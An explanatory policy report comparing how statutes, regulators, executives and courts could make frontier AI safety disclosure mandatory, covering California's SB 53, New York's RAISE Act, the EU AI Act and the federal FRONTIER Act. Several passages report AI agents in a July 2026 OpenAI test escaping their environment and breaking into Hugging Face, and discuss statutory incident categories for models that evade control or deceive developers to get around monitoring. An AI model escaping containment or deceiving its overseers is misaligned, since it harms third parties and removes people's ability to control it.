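# Whether legislatures, regulators or courts should make frontier AI safety disclosure mandatory

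## What developers disclose, and what it takes to make it a legal duty

Frontier AI safety disclosure means that companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models report how they manage the models' dangers, what their safety tests found and what has gone wrong. These companies are usually called frontier developers, and several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations in training. For years developers disclosed this information voluntarily. The European Union, South Korea and several US states have now passed laws requiring some of these disclosures, and members of Congress have proposed a federal version.

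People agree more on what developers should disclose than on who should require it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine sets of rules and proposals: six US state bills, a European code of practice, a list of company pledges and a proposal by the developer Anthropic. Under all nine, the developer writes a safety plan, publishes at least part of it, assesses its models for severe risks and acts on the results. A legislature could require these steps by statute, a regulator could fill in the details of a broad law, an executive could use powers it already has, or courts could force disclosure through lawsuits.

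### Three documents

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic publishes one called the Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes thresholds of dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company intends to have in place when a model crosses one. In California, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators in New York and Illinois later used the same casualty figure.

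Developers publish a model report with a new model, describing its capabilities, limits and safety test results. They often call it a system card; the term in the California and New York statutes is transparency report. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Readers can check that judgment only as far as the company publishes its evidence.

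An incident report notifies a public authority that a model has caused harm, escaped control or been stolen, as the law defines those events. Reports filed in California are confidential, so the best-known account of an incident is one that a company chose to publish. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. In August OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Members of both parties in Congress responded with bills, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes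 several of them.

The US state laws require developers to publish frameworks and model reports and to send incident reports to government. Developers may use a powerful model internally long before releasing it, so a report tied to release comes too late to cover that use. The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* therefore requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The office receives these summaries and the incident reports through a single confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public-records law, but from 2027 the public will get a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information on the incidents.

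Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, by contrast, give their full frameworks and model reports to the regulator and must publish a summary only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

### The voluntary years

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House they would test models before release, share information about risks and report publicly on capabilities and limits. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, which 20 companies have signed by CSIS's count, added a promise to publish safety frameworks. No authority could punish a company for breaking either set of commitments.

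The record since then is patchy. CSIS cites a scorecard by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, in which Anthropic earned a B– for keeping its Seoul promises and the other leading developers earned a C or worse. It also cites the Future of Life Institute, which found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Both groups campaign for stricter rules and use their own criteria, so their assessments deserve some caution. But California's legislators came to a similar view. In the findings that open SB 53, they credited the major developers with making safety frameworks an industry practice but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

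A company can also weaken its own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. That month, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

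A disclosure law can still let developers weaken their safety commitments. California's statute requires a large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to follow its published safety framework, but the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law lets the state penalise a developer for departing from its framework, but not for making the framework less ambitious.

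### Four jobs in every mandate

Turning voluntary disclosure into a legal duty involves four tasks: deciding that there is a duty, defining what it requires, updating it as models change and enforcing it. No existing law gives all four to a single institution.

California's Legislature created the duty and listed the topics a safety framework must cover, but it set no standards for them. According to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill, developers need only explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, so the companies decide much of what the duty requires. Each year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but only the Legislature can adopt the changes. The Office of Emergency Services reads the incident reports but cannot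 fine anyone, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

New York's legislators gave more of the work to a regulator. A new office called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), inside the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI statute. The law firm Davis Polk notes that DIGIT enforces some of the duties, the Attorney General enforces others, and DIGIT can approve federal rules as a substitute for the state's incident reporting. The department has already begun to fill in details. Its current guidance requires the summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul also shaped the law by approving the bill on condition that the legislature pass amendments bringing it closer to California's.

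European legislators gave developers of the most capable models four broad duties (to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity). They left the practical measures to the code of practice, which outside experts drafted and companies may choose to sign. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also designate a model that falls below the computing threshold and subject it to the heaviest duties, a power no California agency has.

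Some enforcement can go to independent verifiers, which are private bodies, registered or licensed by government, that check whether developers comply. Illinois requires yearly independent audits of compliance from 2028. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, would have a new under secretary of commerce license organisations to assess developers' practices. Verifiers can supply technical staff that a state office lacks, but somebody still has to act on what they find.

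### How each instrument binds, and who can undo it

A statute, a law passed by a legislature, binds every company it covers from its effective date, whether or not the company agreed. The legislature can later amend or repeal it, and a court can strike it down for violating a constitution. Legislators sometimes back down before a court rules. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026 with a law based mainly on notices, while suits by the developer xAI and the US Justice Department were pending.

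A delegated rule is one that a regulator writes under authority from a statute, and it binds companies as the statute does. US federal agencies normally make such rules by notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may submit written comments, and the agency must respond to the significant ones and explain its final text. Repealing the rule generally takes the same procedure. A court can set the rule aside if the agency exceeded its authority or did not give adequate reasons, and legislators can override it with a new statute.

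Agencies also seek comment on documents that are not rules of this kind. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, sought comment on a policy statement about conflicts between state AI laws and federal law. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it interprets the law and plans to apply it, and a company does not break the law merely by disagreeing with the statement.

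Existing powers are those an executive body already holds under older, general laws, such as the power to demand documents or punish deception. Officials can use them quickly because they don't need a new law. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the federal government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But such an order can do only what the older law allows, and export controls are designed to restrict access, not to inform the public. A presidential executive order instructs federal officials, and it reaches companies only where a statute gives those officials power over them. Executive orders are also easy to withdraw. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110, on his first day back in office in January 2025.

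A court judgment binds only the parties to the case. It may order a company to pay damages, stop a practice or publish something, and other companies will take note because later courts may follow the reasoning. An appeals court can reverse the judgment, and a legislature can change the underlying law for the future. Much of the information that lawsuits uncover comes out before judgment, in discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over documents, often under a confidentiality order. A plaintiff first needs a legal claim, and the new state statutes provide few. The RAISE Act gives private parties no right to sue over violations, as National Law Review points out, and in California only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. Private suits against developers therefore have to rest mostly on other law, such as negligence or consumer protection.

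Federal law can displace any state mandate, which is called preemption. A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. How much state law survives depends on the wording of the federal law, as the FRONTIER Act shows. As introduced, its section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November 2026, one of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, released an outline that would replace this with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

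An executive order is a weaker tool for displacing state law. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court but did not itself cancel any of them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Where the law stands in December 2026

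California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect about three months later, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amendments adopted California's thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Illinois statute, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027, according to the trade publication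 The Paypers. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, puts its first audits in 2028.

At the federal level, Tam finds mostly voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and several bills that Congress has not passed. The FRONTIER Act, which representatives proposed on 23 July 2026, would require model reports, risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, among other things (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026) note that Trahan was reworking the bill and might advance it without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. If a bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

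Countries outside the United States take different approaches. In South Korea, a government decree under the AI Basic Act sets the computing threshold for safety duties at 10^26 operations, and developers above it report their risk management to a ministry. China has no close counterpart to the US frontier statutes. Its generative AI rules apply to services offered to the public, and providers whose services could sway public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The UK government listed no frontier AI bill in its September 2026 AI update, though a parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law that month.

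| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Who administers, checks or enforces it | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Statute (SB 53) | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues for penalties | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Statute (RAISE Act) | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | Statute (SB 315) | Independent auditors check compliance | Start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
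| US federal | No statute in force; FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) pending; voluntary accord and testing agreements | No body for a general disclosure duty; the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security | None |
| European Union | Regulation (AI Act), with a voluntary code of practice | European AI Office | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine from 2 August 2026 |
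| United Kingdom | No frontier AI statute; the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers | No body for a mandatory duty | None |
| South Korea | Statute (AI Basic Act) and government decree | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China | Regulators' rules (Interim Measures on generative AI services) | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other agencies | 15 August 2023 |

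### Five tests for choosing an institution

Different institutions can do different jobs, so each should be judged on the job it would do. Speed includes both the time from proposing a disclosure duty to bringing it into force and the time needed to change that duty when models change. An institution can be fast at one and slow at the other.

Officials need expertise to tell an informative disclosure from an empty one. An official who receives a report on an incident like the Hugging Face break-in has to understand what the agents did, notice what the developer left out and know what to ask next. That requires technical staff and access to evidence, and legal authority alone doesn't provide either.

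Under-enforcement means leaving a legal duty unchecked or unpunished, so that compliance stays voluntary in practice. Overreach means requiring more than the law permits or the purpose justifies. A regulator might go beyond its statute, or a legislature might demand details that help attackers more than the public. In the United States, overreach also raises the problem of compelled speech, where the government forces someone to make a statement. Courts review compelled speech under the First Amendment.

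Legitimacy depends on who made the decision and whether the public can hold them to account for it. Elections, open procedures and the influence of the regulated companies all affect it. A few developers have most of the technical knowledge that rule-makers need, so they advise on nearly every draft. An elected legislature that copies a company's proposal word for word may have less legitimacy than an appointed regulator who published a draft and answered its critics.

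## The case for a statute that spells out the duty

People who favour a detailed statute want elected legislators to decide what frontier developers disclose and write it into the law, leaving little for officials to fill in later. In California in 2025, they included State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53; Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it; and Anthropic, which backed it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law made California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety and transparency.

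### Why put the details in the law

If legislators write the details themselves, the hard choices stay with people who vote on the wording in public and whom voters can remove. Newsom also thought a state could set an example while Congress had no law of its own, and called SB 53 "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

A statute that spells out the duty gives companies certainty. A developer planning a training run can compare its computing budget with the statutory threshold and see which duties will apply before it spends the money. California's legislators wanted to preserve that certainty, so when they asked the Department of Technology for yearly advice on the definitions, they told it to favour ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that let a developer work out its status before training starts.

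Anthropic's argument for SB 53 was about competition. In its letter of support, quoted in the 11 September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the company said the bill would formalise what it and other large developers already did. It warned that without a law, developers "could face growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also stood to benefit, since a law modelled on its own practices would require little change from it and would bind its rivals. The worry was still reasonable. A few months later, Anthropic itself retreated from its pause pledge, and SB 53, by then in force, does not forbid such changes.

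A statute is also harder to undo than an executive order. A new California governor cannot withdraw SB 53 alone, because repeal takes another bill, though federal law could still preempt it.

Supporters also expect a precise statute to hold up better in court. A company cannot argue that an agency exceeded its authority if the legislature set the terms itself, and exact definitions leave less room to complain of vagueness. SB 53 has a severability clause, so if a court strikes down one provision, the others survive. The First Amendment risk remains, because the law still compels companies to speak.

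### What SB 53 requires

The law covers a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that threshold, which makes it harder to avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The revenue test for large frontier developers includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company counts as large.

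Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute's casualty and damage figures apply only if the harm arises in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Risks from information available elsewhere in much the same form do not count, and neither does a fall in a company's share value.

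**The safety framework.** A large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing for them;
- applying safeguards based on the results;
- reviewing those results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
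- updating the framework;
- protecting unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, from theft;
- responding to incidents;
- making sure its own staff follow the framework;
- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year, as well as comply with it.

Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, giving basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A system card that contains this information is enough. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity,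 public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the original for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though a statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

**Incident reports.** Four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

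- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

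A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to alert an authority that can respond, such as the police. The report to the office need only give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office has to review only those from developers.

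The three-month interval for summaries of internal-use risk is only a default. According to AGORA's copy of the statute, a large developer can specify "another reasonable schedule" in writing.

The law protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the protected disclosure contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that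 it would have done the same without the disclosure. Other staff have only the protection of California's general whistleblower law.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers, up to $1 million per violation depending on its severity. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents and publish the basic facts about their models, but they face no civil penalty under the act if they don't.

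### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Wiener's first attempt went much further. SB 1047, which the Legislature passed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a full safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required outside audits. Penalties could reach 10% of the computing cost of training a model, and 30% for repeat offences, if the model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. A new Board of Frontier Models could have changed by regulation which models the law covered.

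Newsom vetoed the bill. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading, and said any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself".

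He then asked three experts to lead a study: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025. Under its principle of "trust but verify", developers would disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and independent parties would check those disclosures. The group cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a warning against leaving such information in companies' hands. It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers, voluntary ones from users, and broader protection for whistleblowers. It also wanted a way to update legal thresholds and, if necessary, replace the metrics they are based on.

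SB 53's sponsors acknowledged in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) that the report did not endorse any bill, but they presented SB 53 as a way to carry out the report's recommendations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), found that the final statute adopted key elements of the report. Li, Chayes and Cuéllar were more measured, saying in a joint statement in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

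According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and the Senate passed it 37–0 on 28 May. The Assembly passed the final text 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to it 29–8 the next day. The unanimous vote in May is weak evidence of support for the final law, because it came before the working group's report and the main amendments.

### What the amendments bought and what they cost

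In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) had approved a considerably stronger bill. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes made since then "to address opposition concerns". The main ones were:

| Provision | Version the committee approved in July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Changing who counts as a large developer | Attorney General, by rule, from 2027 | Legislature, after a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |
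| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury |
| First crossing of a developer's own danger threshold | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
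| Assessments of internal-use risk | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Replacing the Attorney General with the Department of Technology gave companies certainty. No official can now bring a developer under the heavier duties by rewriting a definition, and companies can argue in the Legislature against any change before it takes effect. The drawback is that an outdated definition stays in force until the Legislature acts. Less flexibility was lost than it may seem, though, because under the July bill the Attorney General already could not have added developers with fewer resources, or ones well behind the frontier, without new legislation.

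The narrower incident definitions reduced the number of reports and made it easier for a company to tell when it had to file one, but they also deprived the state of much of its early warning. If a spy copied the weights of a frontier model, the developer would not have to file an incident report unless somebody got hurt. If an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face in 2026 caused no injuries and less than a billion dollars in damage, it would be reportable only if the agents had also deceived their developer. The working group had valued incident reporting in other fields partly because it captures near misses.

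Dropping the audits removed most of the verification from the "trust but verify" approach. The working group had called third-party risk assessment essential, because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of such a new technology. But commenters on its draft warned that there were too few qualified auditors and no settled standards for them to apply. The July bill delayed the audits until 2030 to give the auditing market time to grow. The final law instead requires large developers to describe how they approach the use of outside assessors, but does not require them to hire any.

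Other cuts drew less attention but also reduced what outsiders would learn. The July text would have required a developer to publish its reasons for releasing a model, the limitations of its assessments and any restrictions it had placed on outside evaluators. The final law requires only summaries. It also gives no whistleblower protection to contractors, including the outside testers companies hire to look for dangerous behaviour.

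Some changes strengthened the bill. The July text said only to "write, implement" and publish the framework, and the final text added an explicit duty to comply with it. The final text also gave basic duties to developers that pass the computing threshold but not the revenue threshold. Those companies would have had none under the July amendments.

The concessions probably did more to secure Newsom's signature than to win legislators' votes. The July version had cleared the committee without a vote against it, and the Legislature had passed the much tougher SB 1047 a year earlier. After the signing, Wiener thanked the governor for "working with us to refine the legislation". Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, wrote in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that SB 53 would strengthen California's ability to monitor, evaluate and respond to critical safety incidents.

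Only part of the industry accepted the bill. The committee's September analysis still listed the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents, though it cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations and said a $1 million fine was excessive for a possible paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, so the concession that spared smaller firms most of the duties moved the law away from the expert advice it was supposed to follow.

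### Self-written standards and fixed definitions

SB 53 lets each developer set its own standard. In July, committee staff arguing for audits compared this to letting students grade their own exams. Requiring developers to comply with their own frameworks may even make the problem worse in one respect. Specific tests and deadlines give the Attorney General something definite to enforce, so cautious lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer text.

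Defenders reply that publication by itself puts pressure on companies. The working group expected that once safety measures were public and verified, weak ones would stand out and developers would compete to do better. But that prediction relied on third-party verification, which SB 53 does not require. The law's ban on false statements fills only part of the gap, because it lets the state pursue a developer for lying about its safety work but not for doing poor work and describing it truthfully.

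The other main objection is that only the Legislature can update the statute. Committee staff acknowledged that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A dangerous model could then fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations and remain entirely outside the law until the Legislature acted. The working group pointed to the EU's more flexible design, in which a scientific panel can alert the regulator to a model below the threshold. Judged by the tests in Newsom's veto message, SB 53 does better at relying on evidence than at keeping pace with the technology.

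Supporters can accept much of this criticism and still defend the law as a first stage. Legislators in 2025 faced an "evidence dilemma", as the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called it. Rules imposed early might turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but proof of the danger might come too late. A disclosure law costs companies little if the danger proves small, and it produces records that legislators can use to justify stricter rules if the danger proves large. SB 53's sponsors called its requirements "minimal" compared with what large developers already did voluntarily. The working group described incident reporting as a first step toward using data to judge the costs and benefits of regulation. The Legislature also wrote in its findings that it might need further legislation if smaller companies' models came to pose catastrophic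 risks.

This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, but it depends on the law collecting the right evidence, and the September amendments made that less likely. Reports of stolen weights, near misses and the first crossing of a danger threshold could help legislators spot risks before anyone is hurt, but the final definitions largely exclude these events. The summaries of internal-use risk partly fill this gap because they can reach the state before a model's release, but the developer writes them and the public never sees them. The yearly reports on incidents, whistleblower complaints and definitions begin only in January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether they will give the Legislature enough evidence to write a stronger law.

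## The case for a regulator that fills in a broad law

Even if SB 53 produces useful evidence, California can change the law in response only by passing another bill. People who favour delegation want a faster way to update the requirements. They would have the legislature decide the purpose of disclosure, which companies must disclose and the limits of the regulator's powers. A specialist regulator would then write the detailed requirements and revise them as models change. In the United States, the main proponents in 2026 were Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and supporters of the FRONTIER Act. The European Union already uses this approach, and New York uses it in part.

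### Why leave the details to a regulator

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, supports the FRONTIER Act largely because it keeps today's safety standards out of the statute. He expects criteria written for current models to end up with the wrong numbers at best, and at worst to stop applying at all. For instance, much of the danger might one day come from how customers adapt a model, which a statute written around tests of the original model would not cover.

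ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* shows one way legislators and a regulator could divide the work. ARI wants developers to tell the government every quarter how far AI has automated their own research, because automation could speed up every other risk. Congress would write the duty and the broad categories of information into law. A regulator would settle the subcategories, the measurement rules and the filing deadlines. Developers might report the share of computing power that goes to autonomous research, and the share of AI output that a human examines. If researchers later found a better measure, the regulator could require it without a new act of Congress. ARI modeled the design on the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter and within days of an important change.

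ARI also argues against letting each developer set its own standard, as SB 53 does, because it does not trust companies to keep those standards high. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the past two years. ARI campaigns for regulation, but Anthropic's abandonment of its pause pledge fits this claim.

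ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards for every developer's safety framework on a fixed cycle. The regulator would decide the standards itself, drawing on developers' evidence and published commitments, independent research, and analysis from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. If legislators wrote the standards, they would have to decide, for example, which tests show that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, and then amend the law whenever the tests improved.

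Under this plan, if one company proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of everyone in the next cycle. The regulator could relax a technical requirement only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. A developer could no longer lower the standard by rewriting its own framework, which SB 53 allows.

### New York's rule-making office

New York's legislators had little faith in delegation at first, and the law they ended with is only partly an example of it. When Governor Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, adds the specifics,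 mostly copied from California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two statutes require identical frameworks and transparency reports. DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services, therefore has a detailed law to build on and fairly few details to add.

DIGIT has a general power to make rules, which no California agency has. It may adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the act. It may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. The statute's examples include giving follow-up information after an incident and sending safety frameworks directly to the office.

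New York copied California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer need not report the theft of model weights unless somebody is killed or injured. California's Legislature would have to amend SB 53 to require reports of other thefts, whereas New York's DIGIT could arguably require them by regulation. A developer might answer that legislators chose the narrow definition deliberately and that an office that "may consider" extra requirements cannot override it. The limits of DIGIT's power will be unclear until it uses that power and a company objects.

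DIGIT has no express power to change the computing and revenue thresholds, so New York depends on its legislature to decide who is covered, as much as California does. DIGIT can recommend amendments in the yearly report it must publish from 2028.

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, while New York gives 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. A company in New York therefore can't postpone its report until it finishes investigating, though it may file an amended one later. Both states also require an alert within 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae notes that in New York this alert does not replace the 72-hour report to the state.

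The Hugging Face attack illustrates the difference between the two deadlines. OpenAI concluded on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried it out. If both laws had been in force and had covered the attack, OpenAI would have owed New York a report by 23 July at the latest, and California one by 4 August. But both states use the same narrow list of reportable events, so New York gets reports sooner without learning about more kinds of incidents.

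DIGIT was still a new office in December 2026. Its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, became deputy director for the RAISE Act on 21 September (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Before that, staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services had been preparing for the law (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

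The registration portal opened on 10 November. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its contacts and its main owners, including anyone who holds 5% or more of a private company. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model gets a new owner.

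On the day the portal opened, Hochul also announced a research centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. Diario Libre's *Nueva York abre un centro para analizar los riesgos y la seguridad* (2026) reports that the centre will bring together 80 experts and use the computers of Empire AI, a public-private university consortium. The centre will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. This help could matter a good deal, because S. 8828 requires the office to review incident reports but not to judge the quality of the frameworks.

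DIGIT's work so far also shows why the difference between binding rules and guidance matters. The statute requires large developers to send summaries of internal-use risk every three months but sets no due date. The department's guidance says the summaries are due 30 days after the quarter ends. A company that filed on day 35 would have missed the deadline in the guidance, but to win a penalty the Attorney General would still have to show that the company had broken the statute or a regulation. If DIGIT adopted the same deadline as a regulation, it would be binding. The 72-hour deadline is already binding because the legislature put it in the act.

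New York also gives its regulator more control over exceptions. A California developer can change the schedule for its internal-use summaries on its own, but in New York DIGIT has to agree.

### The European Union's duties and code

European legislators left much more to others. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models in a few articles. Providers (the Act's term for companies that put a model on the EU market) must keep technical documentation for the regulator, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

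The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws, poses this risk. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and may try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new law from the legislature.

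For these models, the Act adds the four broad duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and cybersecurity. The duties are worded briefly. For example, a provider must report a serious incident "without undue delay", but the Act does not specify a number of days.

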